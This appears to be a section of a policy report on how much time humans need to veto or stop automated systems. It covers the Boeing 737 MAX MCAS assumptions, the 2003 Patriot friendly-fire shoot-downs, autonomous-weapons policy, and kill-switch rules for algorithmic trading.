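Less predictable training seems to help. In one simulator experiment, pilots who had practised with unpredictable and varied scenarios later coped better with an unexpected problem than pilots whose practice had been predictable. The two groups did about equally well in the control tests. Hancock and colleagues argue for this kind of adaptability because highly automated aircraft can get into too many states for checklists to cover them all.

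Pilots can also be taught a routine for handling surprise. Landman and others (2020) taught twelve airline pilots to calm down, observe, outline the problem and then lead, and compared them with twelve who had not learned the routine. The trained pilots made better decisions but did less well on actions that could not wait. The routine is therefore more useful at cruising height than just after take-off.

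### The four seconds assumed for the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wings met the air. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily.

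Boeing considered this possibility and assumed that pilots would deal with it in four seconds, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault they knew from training, and follow the procedure for it. The last resort was a pair of cutout switches that disconnect the electric motor from the stabiliser.

The four seconds came from guidance for test flights. The FAA tells test pilots to wait before correcting a failure they have caused on purpose, because they know it is coming. The wait includes one second for recognition and up to three for reaction. According to *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) by GAMA, an association of aircraft manufacturers, companies seem to have turned this waiting time into an assumption about ordinary pilots. An international panel of regulators that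 reviewed the 737 MAX's certification found no studies to support the FAA's figures.

The available evidence points to longer times. Cardosi and colleagues cite simulator studies from the early 1980s on alerts that require immediate action. Pilots needed 2 to 3 seconds to detect the message, 5 to 6 to decide what to do and 1 to 2 to start doing it, for a total of 8 to 11 seconds. If the average is 9.5 seconds and the relative spread is the same as in the lorry example, about 94 per cent of pilots would need more than four seconds. This percentage is a rough guide because the studies used only one type of aircraft, but the assumption would be safe only if pilots very rarely needed more than four seconds.

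Boeing also had a warning from its own simulator tests. In November 2012, one of its pilots stopped a simulated MCAS failure in about four seconds, with good teamwork. Another pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", because the aircraft gained too much speed to recover. That slow response should have led Boeing to test more pilots, although one response in a tight turn can't show how many airline pilots would be slow in an ordinary climb. A Boeing engineer asked at the time whether to classify the failure as catastrophic on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

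Boeing mentioned the slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that the company had told the FAA about it, and the aircraft's chief engineer said he had not known about the slow response when he approved MCAS.

With MCAS, it mattered greatly whether a pilot responded in four seconds or ten. In its final design, MCAS could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second. A pilot who stopped it after four seconds would limit the movement to about 1.1 degrees. A full activation took just over nine seconds, so a pilot who needed ten would be too late to prevent any of the movement.

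The assumption also affected how safe the rest of the system had to be. In certification, engineers classify each failure by its effects, and more serious classes have stricter design requirements. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". If Boeing had assumed that some crews would respond too late, it would have been harder to defend that rating and the system's reliance on one sensor.

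### What the two crews faced

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 hit the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares what happened on board with what Boeing had assumed.

Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced only the stabiliser's movement and its direct effects. In the real failures, the faulty sensor set off several other warnings before MCAS moved the stabiliser. The captain's control column shook, which normally warns of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments disagreed on speed and height. A pilot who got these warnings just after take-off could reasonably start with the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The stabiliser would then move while the crew was already dealing with another problem.

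On the Ethiopian flight, the main events after take-off were these:

1. The crew retracted the flaps, which allowed MCAS to activate, and it pushed the nose down for nine seconds.
2. About three seconds after the movement ended, the captain partly reversed it with the trim switches on the control wheel.
3. Five seconds after he released the switches, MCAS activated again. This time he countered the whole movement, but the first one still left the aircraft nose-heavy.
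4. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. They then had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up.
5. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim was working again, so someone had probably switched it back on.
6. MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft dived.

The captain first corrected the trim about twelve seconds after the stabiliser began to move. Even a much faster correction would not have ended the danger, because the trim switches stopped MCAS only until five seconds after the pilot released them. Unlike the emergency stop on a factory machine, they did not keep the system off until someone reset it. Only the cutout switches stopped the movement permanently, and the pilots had to understand what kind of fault they had before they could know to use them.

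The Lion Air crew corrected the stabiliser more than twenty times in six minutes without using the cutout switches. The last few corrections were too small. These pilots would look quick if judged by the time to their first control input, but they were responding to each stabiliser movement without knowing what caused it. Boeing had not told most pilots that MCAS existed.

A different crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft the day before with the same fault. After MCAS had activated several times, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. He turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew flew on with manual trim and landed safely. This shows that pilots could stop MCAS, as Boeing had argued. But a safety case that depends on every crew working this out needs an estimate of how many crews will fail to do so.

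### What regulators have changed

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure and what pilots might do in response.
- Other manufacturers of large aircraft should do the same for their designs.
- The FAA should inform foreign regulators.
- It should develop sound methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond.
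- It should then write those methods into its rules and guidance.
- It should set standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first.
- It should require such systems on large aircraft.

The FAA (2020) cleared the 737 MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It activates only once for each genuine event, and a pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the column. These changes matter more than faster pilot reactions would, because a single false reading no longer activates MCAS and leaves pilots with limited time to respond. Pilots also received new training.

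Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the simulator tests the FAA ran before that approval to measure how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. A pilot who already knows which switch to press is a poor guide to how quickly an unprepared pilot would react.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to show that they have used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. They must do this before the FAA approves a new or amended design for a large passenger aircraft. The assumptions must be based on test data or other technical validation, and must take account of what experts generally accept. None of the stop provisions for AI contains a requirement this specific.

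However, according to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, this duty starts only on the day after the FAA issues certain other regulations. The FAA does not appear to have issued them, which would mean that manufacturers still have no such duty more than five years after Congress passed the law.

Other changes have taken effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the law requires a review of the FAA's guidance on cockpit design. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems that move the flight controls without the pilot, and the FAA now treats important changes to flight controls as "major", according to AviTrader's *FAA implements stricter aircraft certification policy following Boeing 737 MAX crashes*. MCAS would have received more attention under such a policy.

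For applications made since 27 December 2020, Congress has also barred the FAA from approving a large aircraft unless its alerting system has certain functions (FAA, 2025). The 737 MAX has its own rules, and the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* describes coming limits for operators of US-registered aircraft that lack specified improvements. Clearer alerts shorten the time pilots need to understand a situation, the step that took longest in the 1980s studies.

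Progress on measuring pilots has been slower. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA had no measured data on matters such as how pilots react when something goes wrong, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. One cause, according to Cardosi and colleagues, is that manufacturers measure response times and error rates but rarely publish them.

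The FAA now uses airline pilots as well as its own pilots to evaluate the training a new aircraft requires, under a policy in *N 8900.649*. Airline pilots are more representative than test pilots, but Cardosi and colleagues report that these evaluations usually involve only two or three crews. If one crew in ten were too slow, three crews chosen at random would all pass 73 per cent of the time.

GAMA wants manufacturers to develop a common method for demonstrating realistic response times, including the effect of surprise. Its working group has since published methods for predicting crew errors (2024) and for choosing representative pilots (2025), according to GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*. Both would help measure response times, but neither provides the missing figures.

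### Thirty-five seconds over New York

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and its Airbus A320 lost almost all thrust from both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived.

The NTSB used simulators to find out whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. Pilots who turned towards an airport immediately landed successfully in eight of fifteen attempts, but they knew in advance that the engines would fail and what they would do. In one further attempt, the investigators made the pilot wait 35 seconds before turning back to LaGuardia, to allow time to recognise the bird strike and decide what to do. The aircraft did not reach the runway.

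One delayed attempt is not much evidence, and even the immediate turns failed almost half the time, but the NTSB was right to test the delay separately. At 370 km/h an aircraft covers 3.6 kilometres in 35 seconds, and without engines it loses height that it can't regain. It would be unfair to judge the captain by the eight successful landings, because they required a turn by a deadline that had passed before he knew about it.

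Cardosi and colleagues note that the NTSB did not base the 35 seconds on referenced data. The NTSB allowed a crew almost nine times as long as Boeing had, and neither figure came from a published measurement. Some of the difference is justified, because choosing between two airports and a river takes longer than correcting the trim, and the crew also tried to restart the engines. But most of the NTSB's 35 seconds was time to understand the situation, for which Boeing had allowed very little.

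### More than four minutes without an explanation

Extra time does not help a crew that never works out what is wrong. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected at about 11 kilometres. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It fell into the Atlantic a little under four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

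For most of the fall, the aircraft was high enough for the pilots to recover by lowering the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but they never recognised the stall. According to the NTSB, French investigators found that the series of failure messages on the screen had not helped the crew diagnose the blocked sensors or connect them with the right procedure. The NTSB saw similarities with the two 737 MAX crashes.

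The stall warning may have made things worse. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer rejected the readings. At times it came back when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm.

### A system that waits until the pilot is too late

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a hard turn or are concentrating on a target. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to an alarm, so the US Air Force uses the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control just before a crash becomes unavoidable.

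The computer continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an automatic recovery now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. The system does nothing as long as the path clears the ground by a safety margin. When that margin is about to disappear, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system at any time.

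Suppose a jet is ten seconds from hitting the ground and has to begin its recovery at least four seconds before impact. The pilot and the computer then both have six seconds to act. The computer can wait for nearly all of that time because it responds in a fraction of a second. An alarm for the pilot would have to sound several seconds earlier, when a pilot flying low on purpose might still be in full control.

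Intervening late also makes pilots more willing to leave the system on. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground, and a system that pulled up whenever it detected a possible danger would interrupt them constantly. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way above preventing collisions.

Auto GCAS entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and was later added to the F-35. The US Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. One was a student who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. His jet fell about 2.5 kilometres in 22 seconds while his instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover. The instructor recognised the danger but had no control over the student's jet, which Auto GCAS pulled out of the dive.

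Like MCAS, Auto GCAS moves the controls without the pilot's approval. It differs in that it acts late and briefly, and pulling up is rarely dangerous in itself because it seldom makes a collision with the ground more likely. The task is also unusually easy to automate because the ground doesn't move, the computer has a map of it, and the same manoeuvre works almost everywhere. Auto GCAS can't help if the aircraft lacks the thrust to climb, as happened over New York.

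### When altitude gives a crew time

The crew of an airliner at cruising height usually has far more time to respond than a driver does. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus ran out of fuel over the Atlantic and glided for about 19 minutes before landing in the Azores. The driver whose car was 200 metres from a lorry had 7.2 seconds. An airliner also has two trained pilots, so one can fly while the other looks for the cause. They have written procedures to follow, and controllers can clear other traffic out of their way.

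Crews have less time near the ground. The two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed and US Airways 1549 all got into trouble soon after take-off, when they had little height to lose and the pilots were already busy. A crew can also run out of time at any height if the fault keeps making the aircraft harder to control. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two MCAS activations without a correction, the column became too heavy to move.

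Pilots have little time to react to another aircraft on a collision course, even in cruise. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which first warns the crew about nearby traffic and then, if necessary, orders a climb or descent. The FAA expects pilots to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds of the order. In an early simulator study that Cardosi and colleagues cite, pilots took between one and seven seconds, so some took longer than the FAA expects.

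In a study of a later prototype, pilots had 40 seconds' warning of the traffic before the order came. They responded in under two seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds. If the response times had the same kind of distribution as in the lorry example, at most about 4 per cent would be longer than five seconds. Because the pilots received several orders during the simulation, they were readier than a crew that hasn't had one for years. But the design also helped, because it let them find the other aircraft first and then told them exactly what to do. They were slower when TCAS reversed an order, such as from "descend" to "climb".

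## Judging the veto window in air defence: the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

A false order from TCAS usually makes an airliner climb or descend unnecessarily. In air defence, a false alarm can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, and the people who might catch the mistake may have a minute or less to do so. During the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. Both times, soldiers had the authority to hold fire, and there is no sign that their controls failed.

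### How a Patriot battery engages a target

A typical battery has a radar, a control station, a power supply and several launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. An engagement goes through these steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and the computer tracks its position and direction.
2. The battery sends out a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. This is called identification friend or foe (IFF).
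3. The computer classifies the object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, from its flight path and whether it answered.
4. The operators add what they know from elsewhere, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, and apply the rules of engagement, their orders on when they may fire.
5. A launcher fires. The operators can still abort the missile in flight.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the crew "on the loop" in the military sense. The veto window then runs from the moment the system treats a track as a target until launch. The option to abort the missile in flight extends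 the window slightly, by about 25 seconds if the target is 25 kilometres away and the missile averages 1 kilometre per second. An operator who believed the target was real at launch will abort only if new information arrives in that time.

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system of the early 1970s meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where classification is harder. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle" because they handle ambiguous situations badly. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to direct each step of an engagement. The veto window is a compromise that keeps the computer's speed and gives a person some chance to catch its mistakes.

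### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 5,500 metres as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The missile killed the pilot and navigator, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

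The battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The crew checked for an IFF reply and got none. The object met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal also reports that they were newly trained and were watching up to 50 tracks.

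They had few ways to check what the screen showed:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, although a power failure might have silenced that as well.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
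- They could have waited. The board thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it was the hardest choice for the crew, because the symbol indicated a missile that would hit them in a minute. The Tornado was actually flying home, so there was no deadline, and the time pressure came from the false classification.

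The board called the battery's operation "autonomous" because it was working without normal links to headquarters, so the word is not evidence that the computer fired by itself. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, while Hawley attributes both shoot-downs to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The difference between approving and not vetoing may have been small for this crew, because the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They would probably have accepted its classification in either mode.

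US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

Two days later, a US F-16 pilot mistakenly fired a missile at a Patriot battery's radar, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The pilot had received a warning that a radar had targeted the aircraft and assumed that the radar was Iraqi. Nobody died.

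The F-16 pilot fired without any automatic mode, so requiring a person to pull the trigger would not have prevented the error. The pilot was trained and had full control of the weapon, but made much the same error as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the warning showed a threat without showing whose it was.

The television reporter Robert Riggs, who was with the Patriot unit, described operators who kept seeing incoming missiles on their screens, some of which did not exist, and had to wonder which were real. The Register (2004) quotes his account of a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting in and shouting at them not to shoot. A veto window is useful when someone who knows better can reach the crew before it closes, but few batteries have an engineer nearby who could do this.

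### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone returned them to ready. On 2 April, this safeguard failed:

1. The system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley says that radar interference had produced the track.
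2. Two batteries reported a missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.
3. The officer in charge of engagements there, the tactical director, ordered the launchers to ready. He wanted only to prepare.
4. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.
5. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

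Lieutenant Nathan White, who was 30 and flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, was alone in the jet and died.

US Central Command found that a battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to another news report in the AI Incident Database. But Hawley says the crew never aimed at the jet, and he doubts they knew for certain that they had engaged it. If he is right, a veto might not have helped, because an operator who checked for friendly aircraft on the missile's track might have found nothing wrong.

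The command centre's staff believed they had to launch quickly to intercept the missile. They could have asked whether any other kind of sensor had seen it. Reports from two batteries must have looked like confirmation, but the second report added little if interference affected both radars. The staff could also have checked which mode the batteries were in. The tactical director either did not know or did not remember that, in that mode, the order to make them "ready" would cause them to fire.

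Under European machinery law, resetting an emergency stop must not by itself restart the machine. The Patriot had no such safeguard, and taking its launchers off standby was enough to let it fire. If the system had required a separate command to fire, the order to prepare the launchers would have been harmless.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, and he is probably right. An interceptor takes well under a minute to reach a nearby target, and in that time the director would have had to discover that the system had fired and that there was no incoming missile.

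### Time, information, communications and training

It would be easy to blame both shoot-downs on a veto window that was too short, but the inquiries point to several causes:

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About a minute | Staff believed they had to launch quickly |
| Information | Very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and no IFF reply | A track for a missile that did not exist |
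| Communications | Equipment missing, with a relay as the only link to headquarters | An order to prepare that the system treated as permission to fire |
| Training | To react quickly and trust the system, with little on false alarms | Not enough for the director to foresee what "ready" would do |

The airline pilots in the 1980s studies took about 9.5 seconds on average to start responding to an urgent alert. If their response times had the same relative spread as those in the lorry example, almost none of them would need a full minute. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had time to press a button but no information showing that they should not fire.

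More time might still have helped by letting new information arrive. The Tornado would have changed course, and the false missile might have disappeared from the screen. In the Tornado's case, though, a working radio link could have helped as much within the original minute.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, reached similar conclusions. Its task force considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. For the friendly-fire incidents it identified three shortfalls:

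- The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises.
- Air-defence systems did not share what they saw, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, over 4,000 for every enemy missile the batteries engaged. With so many more friendly flights than enemy missiles, a system can rarely misidentify an aircraft and still often be wrong when it fires. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in every 20,500 sorties, but two of the 11 engagements Hawley counts, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. An operator who hears that the system almost never misidentifies an aircraft may therefore wrongly conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real.

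The two kinds of alarm also had different records. Nine of the ten tracks that the batteries engaged as ballistic missiles were real. The only track they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case proves little, but the Board of Inquiry also thought the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were much too broad. They covered missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been based on what Iraq was known to have.

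The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions. Hawley agrees that the crews had too little influence over the automatic mode, but he doubts that people can supervise it well. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators have to stay alert for hours while nothing happens, then work out in seconds whether the computer is wrong.

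Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. The Army reduced crews' training and experience after the first Gulf War instead of preparing them for a harder job. It taught routine drills, which are little help in unrehearsed situations. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official label. The Army has since included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017 it had not made the training much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

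Hawley worked on Patriot for decades and had argued against relying on its automatic mode, so he is not a neutral source. But the British inquiry criticised the training for similar reasons.

Semi-automatic mode would not have fully solved the problem either. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of people's role in air defence, examines the Patriot cases alongside three cases in which air defences shot down airliners. In one of those three, the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iran Air flight in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain gave the order to fire.

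### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Patriot in automatic mode fits this definition. The directive is a department policy, not a law, so the executive branch can change it without Congress.

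The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (January 2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A person doesn't have to approve each shot. A commander who decides where and when to switch on the automatic mode may be exercising enough judgement, depending on the circumstances.

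The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. People who authorise or operate the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts from this review some supervised weapons that defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers. These weapons may not select people as targets, and they must still allow for human judgement.

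The directive defines supervision as operators being able to intervene and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. This is better than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which does not require a stop to come before the harm. But the directive does not give a time in seconds, and its definition does not require the military to measure whether a typical crew could intervene in time.

Limiting targets to objects would not have saved anyone in 2003, because both systems classified the aircraft they shot down as missiles. A rule about permitted targets protects people only to the extent that the system classifies targets correctly.

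On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Secretary of Defense what would protect US and allied troops if the new version shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version.

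Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. This is a further weakness because a new order could turn the duty to approve an attack into a mere veto without any change to the machine.

### The case for a very short veto window

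Ballistic missiles leave little time. If one ignores air resistance and the time its engine burns, a missile that flies its maximum range R is in the air for:

*flight time = √(2R/g)*

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². For a range of 150 kilometres, the flight time is about 175 seconds. Suppose the radar finds the missile after 60 seconds, the interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach it, and the interception has to happen 15 seconds before impact. The crew then has 75 seconds to decide.

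That is enough for one missile. If twenty arrive together, the crew has less than four seconds for each. At 9.5 seconds per decision, they would have time for only seven. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against such an attack. He also warns that operators who trust the system too little can slow it down when it needs to act.

Requiring approval from someone further away can remove the defence altogether. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because getting permission often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at the areas Patriot was defending.

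Even a fairly high error rate can be worth accepting. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, L the number of people who die if the battery wrongly holds fire, and F the number who die if it wrongly shoots. Counting only lives, and assuming that the interceptor hits, firing is the better choice if:

*p × L > (1 − p) × F*

If a missile would kill 20 people and a misidentified jet carries two, the battery should fire whenever the probability that the target is a missile is above 2/22, or 9 per cent. For targets identified as ballistic missiles in 2003, that probability was about 90 per cent. On these numbers, a crew that learns nothing during the veto window should let the system fire when it ends. The window is worth having only if the crew can use it to get information the computer doesn't have.

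But the situation may not call for such speed. Nine missiles in 30 days was not a saturation attack, and most of the time the crews could have examined each alarm separately. They could have kept the automatic mode for attacks too large to handle any other way. The system would then need to show clearly which mode it was in, since the tactical director on 2 April apparently lost track of the mode.

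The calculation also looks different for anti-radiation missiles, because p could have been well below 9 per cent if Iraq had few or none of them. Using a single policy for every kind of alarm gives up human judgement even where it would help most.

Other measures work even if the veto window is zero. The Defense Science Board suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted an IFF check with a controller after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The check or the warning might have revealed the Tornado's fault long before a Patriot crew had to make a decision.

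These measures are harder to apply when friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles are all in the air at once. The Defense Science Board expected that Patriot would have to fight aircraft and missiles at the same time in future wars.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

In the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters on the morning of 2 March 2026, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely.

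The shots may have come from a piloted aircraft, although "air defences" suggests a ground battery. The military news site TWZ relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on three people familiar with the early findings, that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Neither Central Command nor Kuwait had confirmed which weapon was used when Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* appeared. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* uses the case to warn about AI in weapons, but acknowledges that the cause may not become public soon. No public finding shows that automation contributed.

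On 4 December, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). A ground battery therefore did not shoot down the jet. The preliminary findings do not establish what part automation played.

Investigators have published more about an earlier case. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Both aviators survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also reports a near miss during the incident. The Navy's investigation blamed too little joint training, weak internal checks and a lack of cohesion between units, according to Abraham (2026) in *Iran war*. A longer veto window would not have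 corrected these problems, though it might have given someone time to recognise the jet.

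## Stopping trading algorithms and AI agents

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to judge one target. In a minute, a faulty trading program can make tens of thousands of trades, too many for anyone to veto one at a time. Financial regulators therefore require automatic limits, backed up by a person and a kill switch. AI agents can also act faster than people can follow, but few rules of this kind apply to them.

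### The EU's kill function

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. If a program has ordered 10,000 shares and has bought 6,000 so far, the firm can use this to cancel the order for the remaining 4,000 but not the completed purchase.

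The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise, someone trying to stop one faulty algorithm might have to cancel every order or spend time searching for the right ones.

The trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk-control team must both monitor trading in real time. Their systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the event. Few stop provisions set a time limit in seconds, and this limit applies only to the systems. People must respond "as soon as possible", which according to a recital depends on a reasonable level of efficiency and expense.

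Automatic controls cover the time before anyone responds. They block orders with unusual prices, values or sizes, and limit how many messages a program may send. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm chooses that number, so a careless firm could set it too high.

The regulation is also more specific than the AI Act about the conditions that should follow a stop. A firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and must test its arrangements every year. It also needs a policy for using the kill function, and compliance staff must always be able to contact someone with access to it.

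### US limits that apply before a trade

The main US rule stops orders earlier, before they reach the market. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), known as Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to have controls that reject certain orders, including those that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The rule sets no time limit in seconds and doesn't need one for these orders, because a rejected order never becomes a trade.

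Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker may use manual checks only when people handle the whole order by hand, such as when a floor broker takes it by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it in person. If any electronic system helps to execute the order, the checks must be automatic because, the commission's staff say, errors in automated processes can compound rapidly. No stop provision for AI makes a similar distinction between systems that people can check and systems that are too fast for people to check.

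Automatic limits can also block legitimate orders. In exceptional circumstances, the EU regulation lets a firm submit a blocked order if the risk team verifies it and a designated person authorises it. The person is then in the loop in the military sense, and can take an hour to decide because the order stays blocked until then. A slow decision can't let a faulty order through, though the firm may lose money if the price changes in the meantime.

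### Circuit breakers

Exchanges can also stop trading for everyone. If the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all US share trading halts for 15 minutes. Trading halts again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and ends for the day if it reaches 20 per cent. The first two halts apply only before 3.25 p.m., according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government guide for investors.

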